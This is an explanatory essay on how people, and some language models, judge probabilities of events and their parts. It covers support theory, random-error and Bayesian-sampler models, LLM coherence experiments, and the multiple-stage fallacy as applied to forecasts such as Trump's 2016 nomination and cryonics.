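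When people make the list themselves, the effort could also limit how much it raises their judgment. According to *Making probability judgments of future product failures* (2012), consumers who imagined reasons why a product might fail judged failure more probable than those who imagined none. As they imagined more reasons, however, the judgment rose and then fell. A second or third reason is easy to think of, but someone who struggles to find a tenth may conclude that little can go wrong.

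### Causes with their own probabilities

Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, tested whether giving a percentage for each cause of a risk changes how likely the overall risk seems. They told 390 people that everyone has a 58% chance of a flea bite that causes a new bacterial infection. One group read that a single kind of flea was responsible. A second group read about seven kinds, and a third read about the same seven with a percentage for each, such as 8%, adding up to 58%. Participants then rated the likelihood of infection on a slider without numbers, from "Not likely at all" to "Extremely likely".

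On a scale from 0 to 100, the ratings averaged 56 for the single flea, 61 for the seven fleas and 48 for the seven fleas with percentages. In a similar experiment with 601 people, about headaches from a medicine, the averages were 59, 66 and 54. Listing the causes made the outcome seem more likely even to people who had just read the exact total, but adding percentages to the list lowered the ratings below those for a single cause. Since everyone knew the probability, the slider measured how likely 58% *felt* rather than an estimate of an unknown probability.

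Adding even a tiny extra cause lowered the ratings. People who read that a medicine gives 70% of users a headache through one protein rated the likelihood of a headache at 7.5 out of 10. Others read that it does so in 70% of users through one protein and in 0.001% through another, for a stated total of 70.001%, and rated it at 6.9. Another 201 people gave similar ratings whether they saw only "70%" or only "70.001%", so the change in the stated total did not cause the drop.

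Karmarkar and Kupor believe that low figures prompt thoughts about why the outcome might not happen, and that people combine these thoughts in a way closer to averaging than adding. In the headache experiment, they asked participants to write down their thoughts and sort them. Thoughts about why a headache was unlikely made up 16% of the total with percentages and 10% without. In their analysis, this difference accounted for about two of the 5.4 points by which the percentages lowered the rating. Asking participants to label each thought as for or against a headache may also have encouraged them to produce both kinds.

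Ingendahl and colleagues traced much of the effect in their reanalysis to a small group with extremely low answers, and suspected a misunderstanding. The spread of the flea ratings fits that suspicion. The standard deviation was about 11 points for the single flea and just over 20 for the seven percentages. If one person in six had answered with the 8% for a single kind of flea, while everyone else answered like the single-flea group, the average would have been 48 and the standard deviation just over 20. This does not prove that anyone made that mistake, but the results could have occurred even if most people were unaffected.

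The largest difference came from an experiment on vitamin B12 deficiency. One group read that the deficiency harms the immune system in 96% of people by affecting one protein, and rated harm at 79. The other group saw a list of 21 proteins, each with a small percentage, and rated harm at 54, though the percentages added up to 96%. Karmarkar and Kupor suggest that the high total may have enlarged the effect. A simpler explanation is that the second group never saw the total, and few people would add up 21 numbers to find it.

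The percentages also affected choices, though less. In the vitamin experiment, 43.5% of the people who saw the 21 percentages asked where to buy the vitamin, compared with 50.5% of the others. In another experiment, people could order up to ten grams of a spice that reduced the risk of a flea-borne infection, at a dollar a gram. Those who had read about one flea ordered 7.6 grams on average, while those who had read about nine fleas, with a percentage for each, ordered 6.9.

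This result is compatible with the usual finding that separately judged parts add up to too much, because the tasks differ. In the usual task, people estimate a probability for each part and tend to make each one too high, and the researcher adds them up. Karmarkar and Kupor's participants received correct small figures and formed their own impression of the total. Hill's search planners also had a figure for each exit when they judged the outside again, but they had chosen the figures themselves, and their judgment of the whole rose slightly.

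### Two answers that total less than 100%

Separate judgments of the parts can also add up to less than the judged probability of the whole, even when there are only two parts. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) asked people questions they knew very little about, such as whether gasoline or alcohol freezes at the higher temperature. One of them must, so the two probabilities should total 100%, but people's answers totalled less. The shortfall disappeared when the question mentioned the opposite possibility.

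In support theory, the two answers total 100% whatever the supports are, so the theory can't explain a lower total. Koehler and colleagues added discounting for packed alternatives, but a weight w below 1 on the alternative makes both answers larger, which raises their total. With equal supports, each answer is 1/(1 + w), which is below 50% only if w is above 1. The alternative would then have to count for more than it does when it is the focal hypothesis. Random error doesn't explain the lower total either, because under the model in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) the two answers also total 100% on average.

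A likelier explanation is that people look for evidence that gasoline freezes at the higher temperature, find almost none, and give a low number, overlooking that they have no more evidence for alcohol. Macchi and colleagues explain sums both above and below 100% by proposing that people often judge a probability by judging the evidence for it. If the evidence for each side seems strong when considered alone, the answers will be too high, and if it seems weak, they will be too low.

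The reminder raised the judged probability of the focal hypothesis, whereas support theory predicts that drawing attention to the alternative should lower it. This result also counts against a more charitable reading, in which people who know nothing deliberately withhold some belief from both sides, as Shafer's theory of belief functions allows. Someone who did that on principle would have no reason to stop when the question mentioned alcohol.

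Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100% for two-way questions, and revised support theory's basic equation so that people can treat the focal hypothesis differently from the alternative. A simple rule of this kind, which is an illustration and not their equation, mixes the usual ratio with the strength of the evidence for the focal hypothesis alone:

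P(A, B) = (1 − θ) × s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) + θ × m(A)

Here m(A) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how convincing the evidence for A seems without any comparison, and θ is the weight given to m(A). Suppose two hypotheses have equal support and θ is 0.25. If the evidence for each seems weak, with m at 0.2, each gets 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 20%, or 42.5%, and the two add up to 85%. If the evidence for each seems strong, with m at 0.8, each gets 57.5%, and they add up to 115%. A reminder that makes the judge compare the two hypotheses reduces θ to zero, so each gets 50% again.

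Idson and colleagues asked people to rate the evidence for and against a proposition, then used both equations to predict the probabilities those people gave. The revised equation was more accurate. An equation that permits more patterns can fit any set of answers more easily, so the better fit is modest evidence on its own. Totals other than 100% are stronger evidence, because the original equation requires the probabilities of two opposite answers to add up to 100%. The original equation still works well on many familiar questions, such as whether a heart-attack patient will survive a hospital stay.

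*The unpacking effect in decision making and judgment* (2015), a review of two decades of research, concluded that psychologists had not settled when listing an event's components raises its judged probability and when it lowers it. The table lists the conditions that seem to matter. The last two rows cover separate judgments of two opposite answers, and the other rows cover a single judgment of the whole event.

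| What the question lists | Typicality of the items | Numbers attached | One person sees all the parts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known members of a familiar category, plus a catch-all | Typical | No | Yes | Little or none |
| Members of a category that is hard to search, plus a catch-all | Typical | No | Yes | Higher |
| Weak examples, plus a catch-all | Atypical | No | Yes | Lower |
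| Strong examples that people would not have thought of, plus a catch-all | Atypical | No | Yes | Higher |
| Scattered examples in place of similar ones, plus a catch-all | Matched | No | Yes | Higher than with similar ones |
| Details people already have in mind | Not the main factor | No | Yes | Often lower |
| Every cause, with the total stated | Not varied | No | Yes | Higher |
| Every cause, with the total stated | Not varied | Yes | Yes | Lower |
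| One of two answers to an obscure question | Not varied | No | No | The two answers total less than 100% |
| The same, with a reminder of the other answer | Not varied | No | Yes | The two answers total about 100% |

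## Random error as a rival explanation

*Surprisingly Rational*, by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, presents a model in which random error in memory is enough to make judged parts add up to more than the judged whole. This can happen even if the wording of a description has no effect on the evidence that comes to mind. Costello and Watts argue that people follow probability theory when they judge how likely something is, but sometimes misread the memories they are counting.

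### Misread memories

Suppose someone estimates the chance of rain by recalling 100 days and counting the rainy ones, with a chance d of misreading any day as rainy or dry when it was the opposite. If it rained on 10 of the days and d is 10%, the person on average misreads one of the 10 rainy days as dry and nine of the 90 dry days as rainy. The count is then 9 + 9 = 18, so the estimate is 18% instead of 10%.

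Misreading is equally likely in both directions, but a rare event leaves many more chances to count a case wrongly than to miss one. If p is the true share of cases in memory, the expected judgment is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

The two kinds of mistake balance at 50%. The expected judgment is too high below 50% and too low above it, so it is pulled toward the middle. With d at 10%, every expected judgment lies between 10% and 90%. Asking again does not remove this bias, because the average of many answers about rain would settle at 18%.

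Now let an event consist of n exclusive parts. Each part's judgment includes its own d, but the judgment of the whole includes d only once:

sum of the parts = (1 − 2d)p + nd

judged whole = (1 − 2d)p + d

The difference is (n − 1)d. For example, suppose someone remembers deaths in the proportions below and d is again 10%.

| Description | Share of remembered deaths | Expected judgment |
|---|---|---|
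| Heart disease | 30% | 34% |
| Cancer | 20% | 26% |
| Another natural cause | 40% | 42% |
| Sum of the three | 90% | 102% |
| Natural causes | 90% | 82% |

The gap is 20 points, or (3 − 1) × 10. It arises because the parts are judged too high and the whole too low, even though nobody has forgotten a cause of death.

If the parts cover everything that could happen, the total for n parts is 1 + (n − 2)d, which is 100% for two parts. Fox and Clemen's pull toward equal shares gives the same formula for yes-or-no questions, with λ equal to 2d. Totals of separate judgments therefore can't show whether people start from equal shares or misread their memories.

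No single value of d fits all the experiments. The physicians' total of 164% for four outcomes after a heart attack requires a d of 32%, while the total of 199% for ten numbers of children requires 12%. Both of Hill's groups of search planners judged five parts, so the same d should have produced the same excess in each. The excess was 25 points for the segments of the search area and 53 for the exits, although groups of 16 with widely scattered answers could differ by this much by chance.

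The two explanations also differ on which figure is wrong. If Hill's planners overlooked exits when they judged the outside as a whole, their 19% could be too low. Under the noise model, both that figure and the total for the exits would be too high, because misreading inflates every judgment of an unlikely event. The 53-point gap between them implies a d of about 13%, and correcting either figure for misreading leaves about 8%.

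### Errors that cancel

If error contributes the same d to every judgment, adding some judgments and subtracting as many others should cancel it. The rule for overlapping events can be rearranged as

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

People's four judgments should therefore also combine to zero on average, even if each is biased. If a combination adds one more judgment than it subtracts, d should be left over.

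Costello and Watts first tested this on data from 83 people, who had judged the chance of weather such as "cloudy", "cold", "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold" on a random day in Ireland. The combination, which should be zero under probability theory, averaged 0.66 points on a 100-point scale. Yet 49% of the judgments of "A and B" were higher than the same person's judgment of A or of B, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In a second experiment, 66 students judged more descriptions, which allowed eight combinations that should also equal zero.

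| Combination of judgments | Predicted remainder | Average, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | 0 | −3.9 |
| A + (B and not A) − B − (A and not B) | 0 | 3.8 |
| A + (B and not A) − (A or B) | d | 25.4 |
| B + (A and not B) − (A or B) | d | 22.5 |
| (A and not B) + (A and B) − A | d | 26.5 |
| (B and not A) + (A and B) − B | d | 26.2 |
| (A and not B) + (B and not A) + (A and B) − (A or B) | 2d | 48.7 |
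| (A and not B) + (B and not A) + 2 × (A and B) − A − B | 2d | 52.7 |

These results include a direct test of the model's predicted increase, (n − 1)d. Splitting "cold" into "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy" added about 26 points, and splitting "cold or windy" into three exclusive parts added about 49. With d at 25%, the model predicts increases of 25 and 50 points.

The two combinations that should cancel are less impressive than their average suggests. *Surprisingly Rational* reports that they average −0.01 together, but this is because one is about four points too low and the other about four points too high. Each is roughly three standard errors from zero, if we treat all 594 values as independent. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) explain in *The Bayesian Sampler* that Costello and Watts later allowed extra error, Δd, in judgments of compound statements. The first combination then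 averages −2Δd × (1 − P(A) − P(B)), which is below zero when both events are unlikely.

Some rules of thumb make the biases cancel without containing the addition rule of probability theory, though Costello and Watts also argue that none could. Someone who judges both "cold and windy" and "cold or windy" by averaging the chances of "cold" and "windy" gets exactly zero on the first combination, because the two averages add up to the sum of the two chances. Someone who answers 50% to everything also gets zero. But both rules give 50 points for the fifth combination in the table and 100 for the seventh, about twice the actual results. The combinations with d left over are therefore the stronger evidence for the model.

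The experiment also gives a separate value of d for each person. Estimates from different combinations agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.79, and people with a higher d committed more conjunction fallacies. But d measures only how far someone's answers lie toward the middle. A cautious person who avoids extreme answers would have a high d without misreading anything.

### A prior on a small sample

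Zhu and colleagues explain the same pull as caution. Their example is a coconut shy, a fairground game in which players throw balls to knock a coconut off a stick. Someone who can recall only one throw, a successful one, has seen a success rate of 100%, but it would be rash to report 100% after a single throw. Their model, the Bayesian sampler, therefore combines the remembered or imagined cases with a prior, a general expectation about how probabilities are spread between 0% and 100%.

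In practice this means adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the sample. If the event happens in S of N sampled cases, the judgment is

(S + β) / (N + 2β)

With β = 1, the single successful throw gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%. Averaged over many samples, the expected judgment is

N/(N + 2β) × p + β/(N + 2β)

This is the noise formula with d equal to β/(N + 2β). In the coconut example, d is one third. From the one remembered throw, the judge would give 67% to "hit", 67% to "hit and knocked off" and 33% to "hit but not knocked off". The two parts add up to 100%, which is 33 percentage points more than the whole and equals (n − 1)d for n = 2.

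In the sampler, a person who recalls a few cases will usually get closer to the truth by moving the raw frequency toward the middle, even though the resulting judgments no longer add up. The two models also differ on how someone could reduce this pull. Thinking of more cases helps in the sampler, because the pull shrinks as N grows, but in the noise model more memories don't change the expected answer, and only reading them more accurately helps.

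The required samples are surprisingly small. A d of 25%, as in the Irish weather experiment, means that N = 2β. With β = 1, which treats all probabilities as equally likely in advance, that is two remembered days. Zhu and colleagues estimated β at 0.27 from how often English speakers use phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance". That value would imply a sample of about half a remembered day, which is hard to interpret, although similar memories do carry less information than independent ones and so would justify a stronger pull toward 50%.

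The two models predict the same average judgments for single events and for statements with "and" or "or", but they differ on conditional probabilities. The chance of frost times the chance of ice given frost should equal the chance of ice times the chance of frost given ice. The noise model implies that the errors cancel, while the sampler allows the two products to differ when the events are closely related. Zhu and colleagues tested such pairs in two experiments and found that the sampler predicted average judgments better. Which model better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on the sample size they assumed.

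### False matches and the start of a search

In some models of memory, errors only raise judgments. Dougherty and colleagues, and later Bearden and Wallsten, explain the excess with one such model, Minerva-DM. As *Surprisingly Rational* summarises it, a judge counts every stored case that is similar enough to the event in question, so some remembered strokes may count toward "heart disease". Each part is then judged too high, and the excess grows with the number of parts. But the same errors would also raise the judged probabilities of both an event and its opposite, and in practice those two usually total about 100%.

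Misreading, caution and false matches all affect the judgment after cases have come to mind. Dasgupta and colleagues propose that the wording also affects which cases come to mind, because people start their search from any example the question names. A list of examples can therefore raise or lower the judged probability.

Zhu and colleagues accept this as the first step in a judgment. A question about "a tax, corporate, patent or other type of lawyer" may prompt a different sample from a question about "a lawyer", and the prior then turns either sample into a number. If a list raises the share of sampled cases that count from 40% to 50% and d is 10%, the judgment rises from 42% to 50%. The pull toward the middle reduces the effect of the wording from 10 percentage points to 8, but does not create it.

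### Where noise and support theory disagree

In the noise model, the marks are attached to the remembered cases. "Natural causes" and "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" refer to the same deaths, so both descriptions should get the same expected judgment. Noise predicts that separate judgments of the parts will add up to too much, but it does not by itself predict that a single judgment will rise when only the wording changes.

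In the college-major experiment by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, naming the other majors lowered the total from about 163% to 143%. Noise cannot explain that drop, but it could explain the remaining excess if d were about 21%. On that reading, noise accounted for about two thirds of the original excess over 100%, and packing accounted for the rest.

If longer descriptions are allowed more error, the noise model predicts an effect of wording, but that effect doesn't match the data. Extra error moves a judgment closer to 50%, so a list should raise the judged probability of an unlikely event and lower that of a likely one, without taking either past 50%. But in the questions about people such as Sarah, the girl with the stuffed animals, adding an atypical example lowered the average from 56% to 45%, which is past 50%. Length also can't explain why lists of varied examples got 66% and lists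 of similar ones 60%, because both kinds named three examples.

The two theories also make different predictions about which parts people should overestimate most. Subtracting p from the noise formula leaves an error of d(1 − 2p), which is largest for the rarest events and negative for those above 50%. In the telephone-number study, the largest overestimate was for two children, the most common number. The physicians put a heart-attack patient's chance of living more than ten years at 69%, which was too high, but noise alone can produce a judgment above 50% only if the true figure is even higher. However, these comparisons use public records, while the noise model concerns errors in reading a person's own memories. Participants who mostly know two-child families could have been reading their memories correctly.

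Like the pull toward equal shares, noise can raise the total for four exclusive possibilities to at most 200%, so it cannot explain the 218% for the statistics student's majors.

A larger data set supports the same conclusion. Before the 2020 American presidential election, Huang and colleagues asked people for the chances that Donald Trump or Joe Biden would win particular states. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) analyse 553 of these participants in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. Two states allow four results, such as Trump winning both or Biden winning both, and the sum of the four probabilities differed from 100% by 125 percentage points on average. A total can fall short by at most 100 points, so many of the totals must have been above 200%. Random error in individual answers also raises this average, because differences above and below 100% do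 not cancel out, so the figure is not a direct estimate of the average excess.

### Language models

Psychologists can also test large language models, which can answer the same question repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested Costello and Watts's combinations on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. The questions covered 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about developments such as Greece leaving the EU by 2025. As with people, combinations with equal numbers of added and subtracted judgments came out nearest to zero, and the deviation grew with each additional unmatched judgment. The larger model in each family was more consistent.

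When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, the models' answers varied most around 50% and least near 0% and 100%, as people's do. The sampler predicts this pattern because small samples vary most when an event is about as likely as not. In the original noise model, which counts every memory, the variance is d(1 − d)/m for m memories, whatever the probability. But a version that first draws a sample of memories could produce the same pattern as the sampler, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results do not distinguish between the two models. They prefer the sampler because predicting the next word resembles an implicit form of Bayesian inference.

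Newer models mostly no longer show this pattern. Imannezhad and colleagues gave the election questions to the August 2025 version of GPT-5, matching each run to the age, sex, education and home state of one human participant.

| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss for two opposite results in one state | 25 points | less than 0.01 points |
| Average miss for four results in two states | 125 points | 0.1 points |
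| Judgments of "A and B" above A or B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Judgments of "A or B" below A or B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

Even a pull with a d of 5% would have added 10 points to the total for the four results. Each prompt included GPT-5's seven most recent questions and answers, which gave it some help. It may also have used information about who won, despite the instruction to answer as if the election had not happened, and certainty about the results would make it easy to give answers that add up to 100%.

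Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared asking questions separately with asking them together. One item describes Tomasz, who hikes every weekend with a camera and a notebook of birds, and asks how likely it is that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. This combination cannot be more likely than his driving a long-haul truck. Putting each question in its own prompt raised the probability of the combination relative to the single statement by 2.3 to 3.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The effect is similar but larger in people, who are more consistent when they can compare the descriptions. Even with separate prompts, Sonnet and the higher-effort setting of Gemini rated the combination less likely than the single statement on average, so the increase did not always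 produce an error.

Separate prompts can also reveal whether an inconsistency is random. In *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), models read, for example, a report of an event and the track record of its source. In one prompt, the model estimates how likely the report is to be true. In others, it estimates how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the report is to be true if the source is careful or careless. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that the source is careful, a 90% chance that the report is true if the source is careful, and a 50% chance if the source is careless. Its direct answer should then be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%, or 74%.

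Across seven models from 2026, the average gap between the direct and the calculated answer was smallest for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, at 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. It was largest for Claude Haiku 5.5, at 0.37 in log-odds, or about nine percentage points for a probability near 50%. Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200.

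Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap between direct and calculated answers, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the gap. Gemini's gaps tended to persist across wordings. Haiku's direct answers tended to be slightly higher than its calculated ones, and Gemini's slightly lower, so the models do not share one bias. These questions test the law of total probability rather than subadditivity, but they separate random error from lasting error more cleanly than most experiments with people do.

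*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports the closest test of support theory, using Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Each of 160 items had three possible labels, only one of which applied. One set of items asked whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When asked about the labels one at a time, Jev gave probabilities that totalled 114% on average, and more than 100% for 159 of the items. But listing the alternatives did not raise its judgments. Jev gave "either Y or Z" a probability five percentage points lower than "not X", which describes the same cases.

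Jev's averages partly fit the noise formula. A single label should average 33.3% and got 38.0%, while "either Y or Z" should average 66.7% and got 62.4%. A d of about 14% accounts for both, but not for "not X", which averaged 67.4% and showed no pull toward the middle. Jev's answers to identical requests differed by only 1.2 points on average. Misread memories could produce so strong a pull with so little scatter only if each judgment drew on roughly a thousand memories. A fixed lean toward the middle, like the sampler's prior, is a simpler description.

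Li and colleagues gave the same items to Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model. When they used the likelihood of "yes" as the model's first word as its probability for each label, the probabilities for the three labels added up to 71%. The total was about 103% when they had the model write out its probabilities.

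## Whether chains of stages and lists of routes err in opposite directions

A small error in each part of a forecast can become a large one when the forecaster multiplies or adds the parts. The best-known warning about multiplying is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. It describes arguments in which someone lists stages that must all happen before an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small final answer. Yudkowsky used to call this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". People can defend the small answer as a way to avoid the conjunction fallacy, the contrasting error of rating a detailed story more likely than one of its own parts.

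### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes the calculation, which assumes a 50% chance of surviving each stage of the campaign. The Arbital entry *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the stages as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Six stages at 50% give 0.5⁶, or 1.6%.

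By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put it at 74%, which Yudkowsky splits into roughly 90% for collecting enough delegates and 80% for then winning the convention.

One of three faults Yudkowsky finds in the usual argument of this kind is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. The probability for each stage should assume that every earlier stage succeeded, but people often leave out that assumption. Even someone who knows the rule will find it hard to follow, because imagining four surprising successes changes people's minds less than seeing them happen.

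An invented example shows how large the change should be. Suppose a forecaster thinks a candidate has a 90% chance of being weak and a 10% chance of being strong. A weak candidate would pass each stage 40% of the time, and a strong one 90% of the time. The chance of passing the first stage is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 90%, or 45%. Each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong, so the conditional chances for the next five stages are 50%, 58%, 68%, 77% and 83%. Multiplying all six gives a 5.7% chance of passing every stage, whereas using 45% throughout would give 0.8%.

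Another fault is that people overlook alternative ways of reaching the outcome, so a stage on the list may not be necessary. Finally, people tend to give probabilities near the middle of the scale, so a long enough list can push the estimate for any outcome toward zero, even if the reader supplies the figures. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

Silver's forecast is a poor example of the last fault. A partial pull toward the middle doesn't change a probability that is already 50%. Higher figures could all become 50% only if the forecaster gave passing and failing equal chances whatever the evidence. A uniform 50% for six very different stages does look a little like that. Yudkowsky doesn't think that overlooked alternatives played a critical role, although according to Arbital, Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight in the sixth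 stage. The failure to condition on earlier success is the most plausible of the three explanations.

But comparing 25% with 74% probably overstates that failure. Silver's figure assumed only that Trump had passed four stages, while traders in March also knew how large the victories had been and who was still in the race.

In May 2016 Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate (quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky*, 2016). With six equal stages, a final answer of 10% to 15% requires a probability of 68% to 73% at each stage. Raising each stage by about 20 points therefore makes the final answer six to ten times larger. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees with Silver that the lack of a real statistical model was part of the problem, and argues that the data had pointed toward Trump for a long time.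 If so, a single overall guess that ignored the same data could have been just as wrong.

### Whether multiplying is a fallacy

The rule for multiplying stages is a theorem of probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The chain rule of probability holds for any number of events, whether or not they depend on each other, so the mistake must lie in the figures or in the choice of stages. If some stages are optional, the product is still the correct probability that all of them happen, but the outcome can be more likely. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that the word "fallacy" obscures this point. A critic can use the word to dismiss any forecast that has stages without finding an error in it.

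Yudkowsky most harshly criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had used about 30 probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that the figures had been conditional from the start. For example, his probability that the cryonics organisation would go out of business was conditional on society not having collapsed. Kaufman saw only one main path to revival, by scanning the brain and running it as a simulation, and put the chance of physical revival below 0.1%. He was not a motivated sceptic, since he had set a threshold before building the model and would have signed up if the answer had exceeded it.

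Kaufman accepted that conditioning is hard. He tried to allow for it by giving a low probability to the simulation being too expensive, since a society that got that far would probably have very cheap computers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that such adjustments don't go far enough. On Kaufman's figures, the chance of being frozen and kept frozen successfully was only about 3%. If that did happen, it might be because cryonics had become large and successful, in which case most of the later obstacles would be smaller too. Kaufman would have had to revise nearly all the later figures together, and it is hard to be confident of having done that for a list of 30.

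The pull toward the middle had also affected the first version of the model. Kaufman had included so many categories for "other" failures that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. Five such categories at 24% each would be enough to produce that figure. He cut them down in a later version.

Kaufman's best case for the method is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps. If 30% of an online shop's visitors open a product page, 20% of those add something to the basket and half of those pay, then 3% of visitors buy something. According to Kaufman, such estimates do much better than guesses at the overall rate. But a business gets conditional figures by counting how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, which nobody can do for frozen people and the obstacles to their revival.

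There is little direct evidence on whether stages improve forecasts of one-off events. According to a comment quoted below Yudkowsky's post, the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting research programme, used the method "all the time", but this doesn't show that it made them good forecasters. niplav tested it on GPT-4 with 100 questions from a forecasting site. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gave an average log score of −0.206, compared with −0.439 for direct answers (zero is perfect). niplav had put a 75% probability on the opposite result. The prompt for stages also made the model write out its reasoning, while the direct prompt allowed only a number, so the extra reasoning may have helped more than the multiplication, as niplav suspects. If most of the questions resolved "no", any method that pushed probabilities toward zero would also have scored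 well.

### The reverse fallacy

The reverse multiple-stage fallacy is the proposed mirror image of the error with chains. Someone who wants an event to look likely can list many mutually exclusive routes to it, slightly overestimate the probability of each, and add the probabilities to get a large total. People seldom write out this sum. More often they call the case for an event "disjunctive", meaning that any of several routes would be enough, and leave readers to form their own impression of the total. As with chains, the arithmetic is valid, so a long list of routes is misleading only if the probabilities are too high or the routes overlap.

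The pull toward the middle can produce both errors. In the noise formula from *Surprisingly Rational*, a d of 10% turns a true probability p into an average judgment of 0.8p + 10%. If the formula also applies to the conditional probabilities in a chain, a stage with a 90% chance is judged to have an 82% chance. Six such stages have a 53% chance of all happening (0.9⁶), but the forecaster's answer is 30% (0.82⁶). A route with a 2% chance is judged to have an 11.6% chance, so the judgments for six exclusive routes add up to 70%, when the true total is 12%.

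Both errors grow as the forecaster divides the same outcome into more equal parts.

| Number of parts | Chain, true probability 53% | List, true probability 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 20% |
| 2 | 47% | 30% |
| 3 | 42% | 40% |
| 6 | 30% | 70% |
| 12 | 16% | 130% |
| 24 | 5% | 250% |

But chains come out too low only if their stages are likely. The formula raises every probability below 50%, so six stages with a true probability of 30% are each judged at 34%, and their product rises from 0.07% to 0.15%. One unlikely stage can reverse the error. Stages of 90%, 90% and 10% have a true product of 8%, but the judged figures of 82%, 82% and 18% give 12%.

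Lists have no such exception. If n exclusive routes have a true total of P, the judged total is too high by

d × (n − 2P)

Since P cannot exceed 100%, this is positive for any list of three or more routes. If one route is more likely than not, the formula understates it, but the overestimates of the other routes outweigh that. Lists and chains therefore err in opposite directions only when most of the chain's stages are likely, as with the safety checks before a flight. When the stages are unlikely, the pull toward the middle makes the chain's final figure too high, as it does for a list.

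### Naming the points of failure

Support theory gives a different reason to expect opposite errors. A chain of stages also lists the points where the outcome could fail, so Silver's six stages are six ways for Trump to lose. If the focal hypothesis is that Trump wins the nomination, the stages unpack the alternative hypothesis, which should increase its support and lower Trump's judged chance of winning. A list of routes unpacks the focal hypothesis and should raise its judged probability.

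This prediction is derived from the theory's assumptions and is not an experimental result. It also concerns a single overall judgment. Someone could read Silver's list, do no arithmetic, and still give Trump a lower probability. If the same person then multiplied a probability for each stage, any error from the pull toward the middle would be separate from this effect.

An experiment could tell the two apart by asking four groups the same forecasting question, such as whether a building will open by a certain date. The first group would see only the question. The second would also read about the project's stages, described as points where it could fail, and the third would read about the same stages described as steps toward opening. Each person in these three groups would give one overall probability. The fourth group would give a conditional probability for every stage, and the researchers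 would multiply them.

Support theory predicts a lower answer from the group that reads about failures than from the group that sees only the question. The noise model predicts no difference between them, but a lower product from the fourth group if the stages are likely. Another group reads about steps toward opening because a detailed success story may raise the judgment, as in the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman found conjunction errors in forecasts as well as in descriptions of people. If the researchers chose questions that would soon have answers, they could also learn which wording produced the most accurate judgments.

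*Medicine in words and numbers* comes close to testing one part of the prediction. Survey participants judged the probabilities of several diagnoses in three medical cases. Some saw a short list with an option for other diagnoses, and others saw a longer list that unpacked that option. The probabilities added up to more than 100% with both lists, and the total was higher with the longer list, whichever response scale participants used. Naming the other diagnoses thus raised their total judged probability. But participants judged those diagnoses one by one, so the result does not show that a list of failures lowers a single judgment of success.

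The prediction for routes is uncertain too, because listing atypical examples can lower a judgment, and so can showing a percentage beside each route. But Ingendahl and colleagues found that the percentages had less effect when people got help understanding them, so the percentages may matter less to forecasters who calculate the total themselves.

### Shared causes

A forecaster with accurate figures for every part can still go wrong by assuming that the parts are independent when they tend to happen together. Suppose a restaurant expects six deliveries, each with an 80% chance of arriving on time. If the deliveries were independent, there would be a 26% chance (0.8⁶) that all six would be on time and a 74% chance that at least one would be late.

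Now suppose that the lateness comes from traffic. On half of all days the roads are clear and every delivery is on time. On the other half, each delivery has a 40% chance of being late. Any one delivery is still late 20% of the time, but the chance that all six are on time is now

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6⁶ = 52%

The chance of at least one late delivery is 48%. Someone who assumed independence would underestimate the chain, in which all six deliveries are on time, by half, and would judge the list of ways to have a late delivery about one and a half times as likely as it is. To estimate the chain correctly, the forecaster has to raise the chance of an on-time delivery at each stage. After five on-time deliveries the roads are almost certainly clear, so the sixth has a 97% chance of being on time.

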